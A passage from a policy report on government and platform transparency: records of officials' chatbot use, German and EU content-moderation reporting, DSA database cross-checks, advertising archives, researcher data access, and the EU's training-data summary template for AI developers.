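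In autumn 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh tried this on a larger scale for Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), sending more than 150 requests to over 120 American local governments for chatbot sessions that officials had used to write laws. Some governments refused, citing legal privilege, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Many were still searching when he published in late November, so it is too early to calculate a success rate.

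One official, Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent the full history of his free ChatGPT account, which held 1,974 sessions from almost three years. In December 2025 he had given the chatbot another county's proposed rules for data centres and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later, the city council passed the ordinance 3–0, after one member praised whoever had put it together. ChatGPT had written or edited most of the ordinance, including the standards for water and noise.

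Hsieh could follow the text from the first prompt to the adopted law, which would not have been possible from the published ordinance alone. But Spell may not be typical. An official with more to hide would have been less likely to hand over the whole account, and Spell's transcripts include a request to reword an email so it would not sound as if the city had broken the law.

Record-keeping rules for officials determine whether such conversations survive long enough for anyone to request them. In August 2026 the National Archives told federal agencies in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. The material may become a record if an official relies on it for a decision, circulates it or uses it to conduct official business. FedScoop reports that agencies must keep prompts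 that staff use for official purposes, but not unused answers or private meeting notes.

Even when material counts as a record, agencies may not have to keep it for long. The National Archives says they may destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the next version. A federal official who used a chatbot to draft a rule, as Spell did with his ordinance, might therefore be free to delete the early drafts before anyone outside knew about the chatbot.

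Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's essay *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) goes further. It argues that the public is entitled to see officials' prompts because they help determine the chatbot's answers, just as the public is entitled to know who helped shape a policy. The National Archives treats prompts more like an employee's rough notes, which agencies have never had to keep in full.

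## Content moderation reports by social media platforms

Outsiders cannot use freedom of information laws to find out how a private company moderates content, meaning how it decides which posts to remove, hide or demote. Germany in 2017, and later the EU, passed laws requiring social media platforms to publish figures about their moderation. The EU's rules produce two separate accounts of the same decisions, so researchers can check one against the other, which they cannot do with New York's bias audits.

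### Germany's network enforcement law

The German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act in June 2017. It applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. When someone complained about a post, the network had to remove it within 24 hours if it was "manifestly unlawful", and usually within seven days if it was illegal but not obviously so.

A network that received more than 100 complaints about illegal content in a year also had to publish a report in German every six months. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019), the report had to explain how the network moderated content and handled complaints, and an incomplete report could bring a fine of up to €50 million. In its evaluation of the law, Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung, 2020) wrote that outsiders had previously known little about how many complaints the networks received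 or how they decided what to delete.

The first reports came out in July 2018:

| Network | Complaints | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 886 (about 1,704 posts) | 362 |
| YouTube | 215,000 | 58,000 |
| Twitter | 265,000 | 29,000 |

Facebook's report made it look as if the platform had almost no illegal content because Facebook collected complaints differently from YouTube and Twitter. YouTube and Twitter added the new option to file a legal complaint to the menu people already used to flag a post. Facebook put it on a separate form in its Help Center, which users could not reach directly from a post. Most people who objected to something on Facebook used the ordinary flagging button, and Facebook left those complaints out of its report.

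Removal rates are also hard to compare across platforms. Facebook removed 21% of the posts in its report, while YouTube's removals equalled 27% of its complaints and Twitter's 11%. But people who searched Facebook's Help Center for a legal form probably complained about different things from people who clicked on a menu beside a post. Before the law, the youth protection body jugendschutz.net made a better comparison by reporting illegal posts to each network as an ordinary user would. YouTube deleted 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%.

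In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, fined Facebook €2 million. It found that the form for complaints under the law was "too hidden" and that Facebook's report therefore covered only a fraction of the complaints about unlawful content. The office said that a network with several complaint channels had to make them clear to users and count the complaints from all of them. Facebook disputed the finding and said the law was unclear. It told the Associated Press (2019) that the decision contained "some helpful new guidance" but that it would appeal.

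People did at least read the reports. German journalists noticed Facebook's low total as soon as it came out, and a regulator then acted on it, which has yet to happen with a bias audit in New York. But the fine was an exception. By the end of May 2020, the Office had opened about 1,440 proceedings under the law, according to a document published by the Bundestag, the German parliament. Only one had led to a fine, which was not yet final.

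The German law also suffered from null compliance. The Office did not know how many networks the law covered, because the law did not give it the job of finding out. By the end of 2019, eight companies had published reports, some possibly by choice. The threshold of 100 complaints added to the problem, because a network could avoid reporting if few people found its complaint form. Instagram at first fell below the threshold.

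### The two channels of the Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. It requires platforms to disclose their moderation in two ways.

The first is the transparency report, which gives totals. All online intermediaries must publish one at least once a year, and "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must do so every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports cover such things as orders from courts and authorities, notices from users, the number of items removed and the error rates of automated moderation. Very large platforms must also describe their moderators' qualifications and languages.

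The second is the statement of reasons, a record of one moderation decision. Whenever a platform removes or restricts something, it must tell the affected user why. Online platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to the Transparency Database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. Very large platforms had to contribute from the start, and other platforms joined in February 2024. By November 2026 the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements.

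The Commission decides which platforms count as very large and publishes the list, so anyone can work out what share of the required reports were published and whose are missing. Outsiders cannot do the same for the database, because only the platform knows how many posts it removed and therefore how many statements it should have filed.

Early transparency reports were hard to compare because platforms chose their own formats and categories, and their reporting periods depended on when the Commission had designated them. From July 2025 the Commission required a standard template, in machine-readable files, with the same reporting periods for all very large platforms. These platforms published the first standardised reports in February 2026 and a second round in August.

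### What a statement of reasons contains and omits

The version of the statement that the Commission introduced in July 2025 has 35 fields. Some record the type of content, the restriction, where and for how long the restriction applies, and whether it is based on a law or on the platform's own terms. Others record the facts behind the decision and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

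Suppose TikTok deletes a comment as hate speech. The database might show that TikTok removed a piece of text across the EU on 3 October for breaking its terms of service, and that software both found and deleted it. But the entry does not include the comment or a link to it, so a researcher can count TikTok's hate speech removals but cannot judge from the database whether the removed content was hateful.

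The public version of the statement also has smaller gaps. It has no field for how to challenge the decision, which the statement sent to the user must explain. It also has no field to show that a platform acted against an account instead of a post. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, note that platforms put such cases under "other" and explain them in free text.

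Platforms often explain little in the free text of their statements. For *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), an independent researcher took one statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model code them and checked the results. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". Another admitted that it did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that it could upload the statement. The sample is too small to show how common such entries are, but both would pass a check for blank fields.

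### Early studies of the database

Researchers began downloading the statements almost at once. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping had filed more than half of them, and 99.8% of the total cited the platform's own terms instead of the law. Only eight of the 33 fields then in use were compulsory in every case, which left platforms a lot of discretion.

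Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They compared these with the platforms' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, with the most at X, formerly Twitter. X, Facebook and Instagram all described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but none of them marked its decisions in the database as fully automated.

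*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) looked more closely at Instagram. Instagram reported about 18 million account terminations for April to September 2024, while the database recorded 12.6 million. In the next report, Instagram's figure was lower than the database's, at 18.5 million against 23.7 million. The number of items Instagram said it had removed fell from 76 million in its first report to under 7 million in its fourth. The reports did not explain the fall, so readers could not tell whether Instagram had become more lenient, its users had behaved better or it had changed how it counted.

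These studies all used data from before the templates, when some inconsistency was perhaps to be expected.

### A cross-check of the first standardised reports

The first study of the standardised reports is *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). It covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube in the second half of 2025.

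The researchers downloaded all 630 million statements that the eight platforms filed in those six months, along with the data files from their transparency reports. They then counted the statements of each kind and compared each count with the matching figure in the platform's report. For example, if a platform reported that it had removed a million posts on its own initiative for breaking its terms, the database should contain about a million statements recording those removals.

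They measured the gap with what they call log-odds, although it is really the natural logarithm of a ratio. If R is the number of actions in the report and D the number in the database, then

log-odds = ln(R / D)

YouTube reported 29.95 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, while the database had 0.17 million. The ratio is about 176, and its natural logarithm, the log-odds, is about 5.17. (The published value is 5.186 because the researchers used unrounded counts.) The log-odds would be 0 if the two figures were equal, 0.69 if the report had twice as many actions as the database, and −0.69 if it had half as many, so proportionally equal gaps in either direction differ only in sign.

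| Platform | Own-initiative actions in the database (millions) | In the report (millions) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | −0.068 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | +0.052 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | +3.299 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | +0.089 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | +3.357 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | +0.425 |
| X | none | 20.87 | n/a |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 | +5.186 |
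| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 | 48.25 | −0.015 |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest score well, as does YouTube for advertisements. LinkedIn and Snapchat each reported more than 25 times as many actions as the database contains for it. X has no score because the calculation divides by the database count, which is zero for X.

Because the measure is based on a ratio, it can hide large differences in absolute numbers. TikTok's report contains 89.5 million more actions than the database, three times YouTube's gap, although TikTok's score is modest compared with YouTube's. Even Facebook's score of −0.068 represents a difference of 12 million actions.

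Mislabelled statements can explain only a small part of the gap. YouTube filed 51.88 million statements in total, of which 48.98 million are the advertising actions in the table. Even if the remaining 2.9 million were all mislabelled own-initiative actions against user content, YouTube would still have reported ten times as many of these actions as it filed.

### Actions that followed a notice

The researchers repeated the comparison for actions that began with a notice from outside the platform. Under the DSA, anyone can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. Platforms must prioritise notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators recognise for their expertise in illegal content.

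| Platform | Actions after ordinary notices: database | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 |
| Pinterest | 335 | 1,362 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| X | none | 388,095 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |

LinkedIn and Snapchat now have the opposite gap, with far more actions in the database than in the report. Snapchat's database figure is almost 600 times its reported one. Snapchat may have labelled ordinary user complaints as legal notices in the statements it filed. It has confused similar categories before. Tessa and colleagues describe how it recorded notices from "trusted flaggers" before the EU had any, apparently because it ran its own programme with the same name.

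Despite its zero, X filed about 220,000 statements, all about illegal content and all following notices, but it did not specify the type of notice. Even if all of them are counted as responses to ordinary notices, X's report contains about 168,000 more actions than the database. The database also contains none of the 20.87 million actions that X said it took on its own initiative.

The numbers for trusted flaggers are much smaller but no more consistent. YouTube reported 84 actions but filed one statement. Pinterest reported 362 actions and X reported 922, but neither filed any statements.

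### Late and implausible statements

Platforms must file statements "without undue delay". X filed nothing on 52 of the 184 days, all of them in the first two months. It then worked through the backlog so slowly that half of its statements arrived more than 30.9 days after the moderation decision. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days. Pinterest missed 16 days in October but caught up within about a week. LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube filed every day.

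Delays could explain some of the differences in the totals, because a statement about a December decision might not have arrived until January. They cannot explain the difference for YouTube, whose statements typically arrived after one day.

The statements X did file are hard to believe. In almost all of them, X classified the content as synthetic media, a category meant for content such as AI-generated images. Only a few dozen concern text, although X is mainly a text platform. In nearly all the statements, X also reported that it dealt with the content on the day it was posted and used no automation.

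A platform's report and its statements can also differ on how much moderation was automated, even when their totals are close. YouTube's two figures for advertising actions differ by less than 2%, but its report attributes a far larger share of those actions to automation than its statements do. This gap is widest for Pinterest. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their statements as fully automated, although their reports describe heavy use of full automation.

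### What the templates fixed

The templates made the study possible because all eight reports covered the same six months and used the same categories, and software could read most of the figures directly. Before the templates, researchers who wanted to compare a report with the database usually had to copy numbers by hand from PDFs and web pages.

Platforms still made formatting mistakes, though readers could correct many of them. Several platforms used the country code GR for Greece where the instructions called for EL. TikTok used country codes instead of language codes for seven languages, so Irish appeared as "ie" instead of "ga". YouTube put its advertising figures in separate files and gave some values as ranges. Trujillo and colleagues corrected for these errors, but doing so takes researchers time. They recommend that software check each file before publication, which would catch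 most such errors.

Readers cannot recover numbers that platforms leave out. Under the template, platforms should report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages, because a system that works well in German may work badly in Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, which is a poor substitute because a Belgian figure, for instance, mixes Dutch, French and German.

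Even with the templates, platforms also used the same words to mean different things, and the accuracy figures show why this matters. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its moderation of user content but a recall of 0.0015. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches, so this would mean it caught 15 in every 10,000. Both figures can be true. Suppose users upload a million videos, of which 10,000 break the rules, and the software catches 15 of those but correctly classifies all 990,000 harmless videos. Its accuracy is then about 99%, even though it missed nearly all the rule-breaking videos.

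For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996. Its software may be nearly perfect on advertisements and nearly useless on videos and comments, or YouTube may have calculated the two figures in different ways. YouTube filled in the required fields, but readers cannot tell from the report which explanation is right. Facebook's reported accuracy of 1.0000 and recall of 0.52 raise a similar doubt.

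User numbers have the same problem. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million people. Trujillo and colleagues added all Dutch businesses and the average monthly number of foreign tourists to the population, and YouTube's figure was still 1.65 times the total. YouTube also left the number out of its data file and linked to a PDF instead.

The study has no control group, so it cannot show how much of any improvement came from the templates. Still, a better form alone would not solve most of the remaining problems. The Commission would need to define terms such as "automated" more precisely and act when a platform leaves a required field empty.

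### How the platforms explain the figures

The platforms give some explanations in their own reports. LinkedIn and Pinterest say they record a post that breaks both the law and their terms under their terms. Snapchat and TikTok say everything they remove on their own initiative is a breach of their terms. X says it takes no measures of its own "on the basis of illegality". This explains why so few own-initiative actions anywhere in the data concern illegal content, but not why a platform would report 20 million actions under its terms and file statements for fewer than one million.

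The database lets platforms indicate that a post broke the law as well as their terms. Only Snapchat used this option systematically, for 28.9% of the actions it took under its terms.

Snapchat says that it does not generally track the language of content and that doing so is impossible for some content. This is reasonable for a service built around photos, and Trujillo and colleagues accept that the template should allow documented exceptions. Google, which owns YouTube, complains that the Commission has not given precise guidance on user numbers, and says that privacy protections prevent it from recognising one person on several devices. But the figures are for signed-in users, which should make double counting easier to avoid. Google also says that a country's user numbers should not generally exceed its population plus its businesses, but its own figure for the Netherlands does.

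Meta, which owns Instagram, seems to have acknowledged the mismatch between channels before the templates arrived. According to Instagram's 2024 risk assessment, quoted by Sekwenz and colleagues, its reporting systems "are not always fully aligned". They add that Instagram generated some statements afterwards from its logs instead of taking them directly from the moderation process. The two channels would then come from different software, possibly run by different teams. Trujillo and colleagues suspect the same of X, whose transparency report was much more complete than its statements.

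None of this shows which figure is right. Both come from the platform, and comparing them will not reveal any action it left out of both.

### Who uses the reports and the database

Academics are the best-documented users. The database has attracted far more research than New York's bias audits or the British register, probably because anyone can download it in bulk. Much of this research, like the work on bias audits, is about whether the disclosures are any good, but some is about moderation itself. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements from the database's first four months and found that platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across the EU and its close partners. They also found that automated decisions were faster and human moderators' decisions were more often limited to particular countries.

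These findings are reliable only if the statements are accurate. If X marks automated decisions as manual, a study of automation will undercount X's automated decisions. Papaevangelou and Votta also point out that platforms do not have to state the language of the content, so researchers cannot use the database to check whether moderation is slower or less automated in smaller languages.

The European Commission offers four ways to access the data, which its *Explore Data Overview* ranks by the technical skill they require. A public dashboard with charts requires little skill. Downloading files takes more skill and up to 5 gigabytes of storage for each day of data. A search interface for researchers covers only the past six months, and a software package for analysing the full records is meant for people who can program. The overview gives no figures for visitors or downloads, so it is unclear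 whether many people outside universities use these tools.

The public database is for intermediaries. Ordinary users have little need for it, because a platform that removes someone's post should send that person the statement directly, when they might want to appeal.

The most powerful potential reader is the Commission, which can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. By mid-2025 it had opened cases against platforms including X, TikTok and Meta. The case against X partly concerned its handling of illegal content and researchers' access to its data, and Kaushal and colleagues suggested that X's apparent lack of automation could count against it. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, none of the investigations had by then identified a specific breach of the articles that require transparency reports and statements of reasons. By contrast, Germany's regulator had fined Facebook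 within a year, based on one report and under a much simpler law.

### Whether inconsistent data are still useful

Several of these researchers argue that flawed disclosures can still expose problems. Papaevangelou and Votta give the example of X, which claimed in its statements to moderate entirely by hand but acknowledged in its transparency reports that it used automated tools. Outsiders could not have caught the contradiction if X had published only one of the two. Sekwenz and colleagues compare the method to financial auditing, where a mismatch between two sets of records shows the auditor where to look. Germany's experience supports their argument. Facebook's total attracted attention there because it was so far from YouTube's and Twitter's.

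A mismatch shows only that at least one figure is wrong or that the two measure different things, and someone with access to the platform's own records has to find out which. Tessa and colleagues propose that regulators and approved researchers do this by comparing statements with the content itself, using the DSA's separate rules on access to platform data. Platforms may also learn to make their figures match without making them accurate. A platform that calculated both figures from the same faulty log would pass every test in the 2026 study.

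Public exposure of problems in the data has also done little so far to make platforms correct them. Within months of the database's launch in 2023, researchers pointed out that X had reported no automated decisions to it, and that Facebook and Instagram had reported no fully automated ones. In the second half of 2025, X still marked nearly all its statements as manual, and Facebook and Instagram still reported no fully automated decisions.

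## Advertising archives and researcher access to platform data

Outsiders can check a platform's advertising archive more easily than its moderation figures, because anyone can save the advertisements in their own feed and look for them in the archive. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to keep a public archive of their advertisements (Article 39) and to give researchers access to data (Article 40). About 25 services have these duties. ChatGPT recently joined them, according to Bruns's conference notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). It counts as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services.

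### What an advertising archive must contain

For each advertisement, the archive must show the content, on whose behalf it ran, who paid, when it ran and how many people it reached. It must also give the main criteria used to target or exclude groups of people. Platforms must keep each entry for at least a year after the advertisement last ran. Users must be able to search by several criteria at once, and software must be able to retrieve entries in bulk through an API, an interface for exchanging data between programs.

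According to the legal analysis *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), if a platform removes an advertisement because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the archive should stop showing the content, the advertiser and the payer. This keeps the archive from spreading a scam further, but researchers who study scams lose access to these details once the platform has found a problem with the advertisement.

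### The 2024 stress test

The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, commissioned the research firm CheckFirst to test 12 advertising archives for *Full Disclosure: Stress testing tech platforms' ad repositories* (2024). The testers captured 100 advertisements on each platform in December 2023 and January 2024, waited 24 hours, then searched that platform's archive for each advertisement by keyword or advertiser.

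| Platform | Advertisements found (of 100) | Main limits of the archive |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 100 | No filters or sorting |
| Snapchat | 100 | Search by exact publisher name; no API |
| X | 100 | Spreadsheet download only |
| YouTube | 100 | No keyword search |
| AliExpress | 99 | Account required; no API |
| Pinterest | 87 | Poor filters and sorting |
| Instagram | 83 | No sorting |
| TikTok | 83 | No filters |
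| Bing | about 75 | No accented letters in searches |
| Google Search | 67 | No keyword search |
| Facebook | 65 | No sorting |

The testers could not calculate a share for Booking.com, Zalando or Apple's App Store, because they often could not tell which of several similar entries matched the advertisement they had seen.

These shares are approximate. With a sample of 100, Facebook's true share could plausibly be from about 55% to 75%. Google's share may be too low because some of its advertisements take two or three days to reach the archive, and because it shows different users different versions of the same advertisement.

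X's archive contained all 100 advertisements but was one of the least useful. The testers had to enter an advertiser, a country and a range of dates, then wait five to ten minutes for a spreadsheet that linked to each advertisement without showing it. Because every search required an advertiser, users could check which advertisements a suspected company had run but could not search for unknown scammers.

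AliExpress blocked the testers several times, once because they scrolled fast enough to look like a bot. Mozilla concluded that none of the archives was fully functional, although most of these companies had no archive in 2019.

### Whether the archives have improved

The Austrian research institute ÖIAT tested four archives in spring 2026 for *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026). All four, including Snapchat's, now had an API. But Google still offered no keyword search, and Snapchat still required an advertiser's exact username. In March, ÖIAT found hardly any Snapchat advertisements in the archive, although Mozilla's testers had found all of theirs two years earlier. Snapchat made significant improvements in April but still came last. Meta, whose archive covers Facebook and Instagram, came closest to meeting the law's requirements.

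Meta's archive also has large gaps. For *A Year Under the DSA* (2026), Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues searched the archives for advertisements that volunteers in Germany had recorded with a browser extension between September 2024 and March 2025. They found 181 of 351 from Facebook (52%) and 399 of 438 from Instagram (91%). The Facebook share is lower than Mozilla's and the Instagram share is higher, but the methods differ too much to show a trend. Meta may have removed some of the missing advertisements, in which case the archive should hide their content.

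Benzaamia and colleagues also compared the archives' targeting information with the explanations users see when they ask why they were shown an advertisement. Meta's archive gave only age, gender and location, even when the explanation mentioned the user's interests. On X, 99% of explanations that mentioned "lookalike" targeting, which shows advertisements to people who resemble an existing audience, had no match in the archive.

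The researchers bought a YouTube advertisement from Google and targeted it only by location, choosing France. Google's archive also listed demographic information and "contextual signals", and attributed all three criteria to the advertiser. Google's software may have added the other two to find a more responsive audience. If so, a regulator using the archive to investigate discrimination would blame the advertiser for Google's choice.

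### Two routes to data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. Under Article 40(12), they can apply directly to a platform for public data, such as posts and their view counts. Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can request non-public data. Ohme and Seiling's examples are records of what users were shown, moderation records and recommendation metrics.

The second route is through national regulators. Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform is based, but the platform's home regulator makes the decision. It checks, among other things, that the applicants belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest, can keep the data secure and need the data they request. The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or the spread of illegal content.

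If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data or that the data is confidential, such as a trade secret. It must suggest an alternative, which the regulator has another 15 days to accept or reject. The two sides may also go to mediation or court, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

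### How much public data researchers can get

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested the first route. They set up one automated account on Instagram before the 2024 American presidential election and another on TikTok before the 2025 German election. The accounts scrolled for more than 200 hours, mostly through political content, and recorded over 4,000 posts along with all the data each platform sent to the browser. The researchers then tried to retrieve the same posts through the platforms' official research tools.

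The tools left out up to about half of the posts and up to 83% of the accompanying data. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of information, while Meta's research API offered 100 and its simpler web interface offered 14.

Two accounts cannot represent a whole platform. The researchers also searched the tools months after some of the posts had appeared, so users may have deleted some of them. Meta gives posts different identifiers in its research tool, which made matching harder, and both companies have since changed what they make available. Even so, incomplete data can mislead a researcher who does not know what is missing. For example, a study of election posts could miss a campaign that relied on kinds of account the tool omits.

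### One team's request for TikTok data

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague tried the second route. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election, which a court annulled after reports of a Russian disinformation campaign. They asked for posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably supply, and for non-public data such as reported content and the company's internal moderation guidelines.

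*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a research team's application for access to TikTok data, submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. The team members work at Dutch universities, so they applied to the Dutch regulator. But because TikTok is based in Ireland, the Dutch regulator could give only a non-binding opinion, and the decision was up to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

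The application failed on five of seven counts. The Irish regulator wanted more evidence of the team's independence and data security, a better justification for the data requested and a clearer account of what they would publish. The team had also not proved that they worked at a university, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

These applicants were experienced. Two had taken part in a European Research Council pilot of the procedure, and they had prepared their security plans to the standard of successful grant applications. They now advise others to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also admit they applied too early, before regulators had published much of their guidance.

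*Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that ran into the same language problem. In 2024 the team sent test requests to the regulators of all 27 EU countries. None of the requests produced meaningful data, and one regulator said it could not accept a request that was not in its national language. The EU had not yet adopted the detailed rules for such requests, so the experiment mainly shows how long researchers had to wait.

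### Requests filed and granted

Researchers had expected to use the new right heavily. Coimisiún na Meán, which oversees 15 of the 25 services, surveyed prospective applicants in 2025. Of the 116 who responded, 103 planned to apply within a year and expected to make 602 requests in total, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*.

*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened. A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). There seems to be no later count and no published total of refusals, so we cannot calculate a success rate. The count also leaves out people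 who decided that applying was too much work.

### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Two of the three breaches concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The third concerned its paid blue checkmarks, which misled users about whether accounts were authentic.

The Commission found that X's archive lacked required details about the content and targeting of advertisements. Pingen (2026) also calls the archive "unreliably accessible" in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. Mozilla's testers had described similar problems almost two years earlier.

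The breach on researcher access accounted for €40 million of the fine. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set data quotas too low and prohibited researchers from collecting public data themselves. The Commission examined how long X gave researchers access but found no breach. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the decision established that platforms cannot use high prices to restrict research. X's top level of data access cost about $42,000 a month after Elon Musk bought the company.

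X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and accused EU officials of "prosecutorial bias", according to Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026). In February 2026, X, related companies and Musk challenged the decision at the EU's General Court. One of those companies, X.AI Holdings, asked the court to annul the whole decision or at least the fines, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). The Commission said it was ready to defend its decision. X had until mid-April to submit a plan for fixing its advertising archive and researcher access.

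### Commitments by other platforms

TikTok avoided a fine over its archive by agreeing to change it. In May 2025 the Commission provisionally found that people could not search the archive properly and that it lacked information on the advertisements' content, targeting and payers. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to show complete advertisements with their links, update entries within 24 hours, give more detail on targeting and improve the search. TikTok had two to twelve months to make these changes, depending on the change. In April 2026 ÖIAT found that TikTok had made none of them.

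The Commission has also accepted commitments from AliExpress. It has provisionally found that Meta and TikTok breached their duty to give researchers access to public data, saying that the companies' procedures are burdensome and leave researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

### What outsiders have found

Journalists and campaign groups had used advertising archives before the EU made them compulsory. Mozilla cites two investigations from 2023 to show why archives matter. CheckFirst's *Facebook Hustles* exposed scammers who impersonated news organisations in Facebook advertisements, and the campaign group Reset described large networks of fake accounts that advertised on the platform. The Commission later opened proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising. The proceedings were still running in spring 2026, and it is unclear how much the two reports contributed to them.

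In March 2026, weeks before Hungary's parliamentary election, the civil liberties group Liberties told the Commission that paid political messages were still circulating on Meta's platforms in the country, although Meta had banned political advertising. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) lists advertisements from candidates, pages acting on their behalf and AI-generated campaigns. There is no evidence yet of how the Commission responded.

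Researchers' complaints about access have had a clearer effect. The Commission interviewed or corresponded with more than 20 researchers and experts for its case against X, and its decision refers to many of their complaints. As of May 2026, nobody had received non-public data through the vetted route, so no findings could have come from it.

### Privacy, security and scraping

Platforms have good reasons to be careful with users' data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. To prevent similar leaks, Meta now replaces the identifiers of accounts and posts and requires researchers who use its API to work inside a closed computing environment. TikTok has a similar environment for researchers outside universities, where its employees check the results of larger queries before releasing them.

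These controls also let a company watch people investigate it. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) notes that TikTok can monitor everything researchers do in its environment. Some platforms ask to see drafts before publication, which may catch personal data that a researcher has missed but also warns the company of criticism. According to a summary of Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, platforms tend to interpret "data" as anonymous totals. Totals protect users but cannot reveal, for example, which posts a recommendation system kept showing to one teenager.

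The privacy argument is weaker for advertisements and public posts, which platforms already show to strangers. Platforms have a stronger concern about scraping, in which software copies information from web pages, because they may not be able to tell a researcher's scraper from one that gathers profiles for fraud. But without scraping, researchers have no independent way to check the official tools. Bekavac and Mayer could measure what the tools left out only because they had collected the posts separately, which they acknowledge may conflict with the platforms' terms for researchers. In the X case, the Commission decided that a platform cannot use its contract terms to ban researchers from scraping public data.

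Goanta and Iamnitchi, whom regulators have turned down for access to non-public data, write that as citizens they would be disappointed if people could obtain such sensitive data without strict safeguards. But they warn that vetted researchers may not be allowed to share the data with anyone outside their team, including the reviewers who are supposed to check their findings.

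## Disclosures required of AI developers

Volunteers could check Meta's and X's advertising archives because the advertisements had appeared on their own screens. Outsiders don't see the data that developers use to train a language model, so they depend far more on the developer's account of it. The EU and California require developers to publish such an account. California also requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York is due to do the same in 2027.

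### The EU's summary of training content

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models released before then have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, so developers who published nothing in the first year faced no fine. The maximum fine is now €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

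The AI Office released a compulsory template nine days before the duty began. It is a six-page Word document in three parts:

- General information covers the provider, the model and the broad types of training data, such as text or images.
- The list of data sources has separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic data (which AI models generate) and anything else.
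- The part on data processing asks how the provider dealt with copyright holders who had refused permission, and how it removed illegal content.

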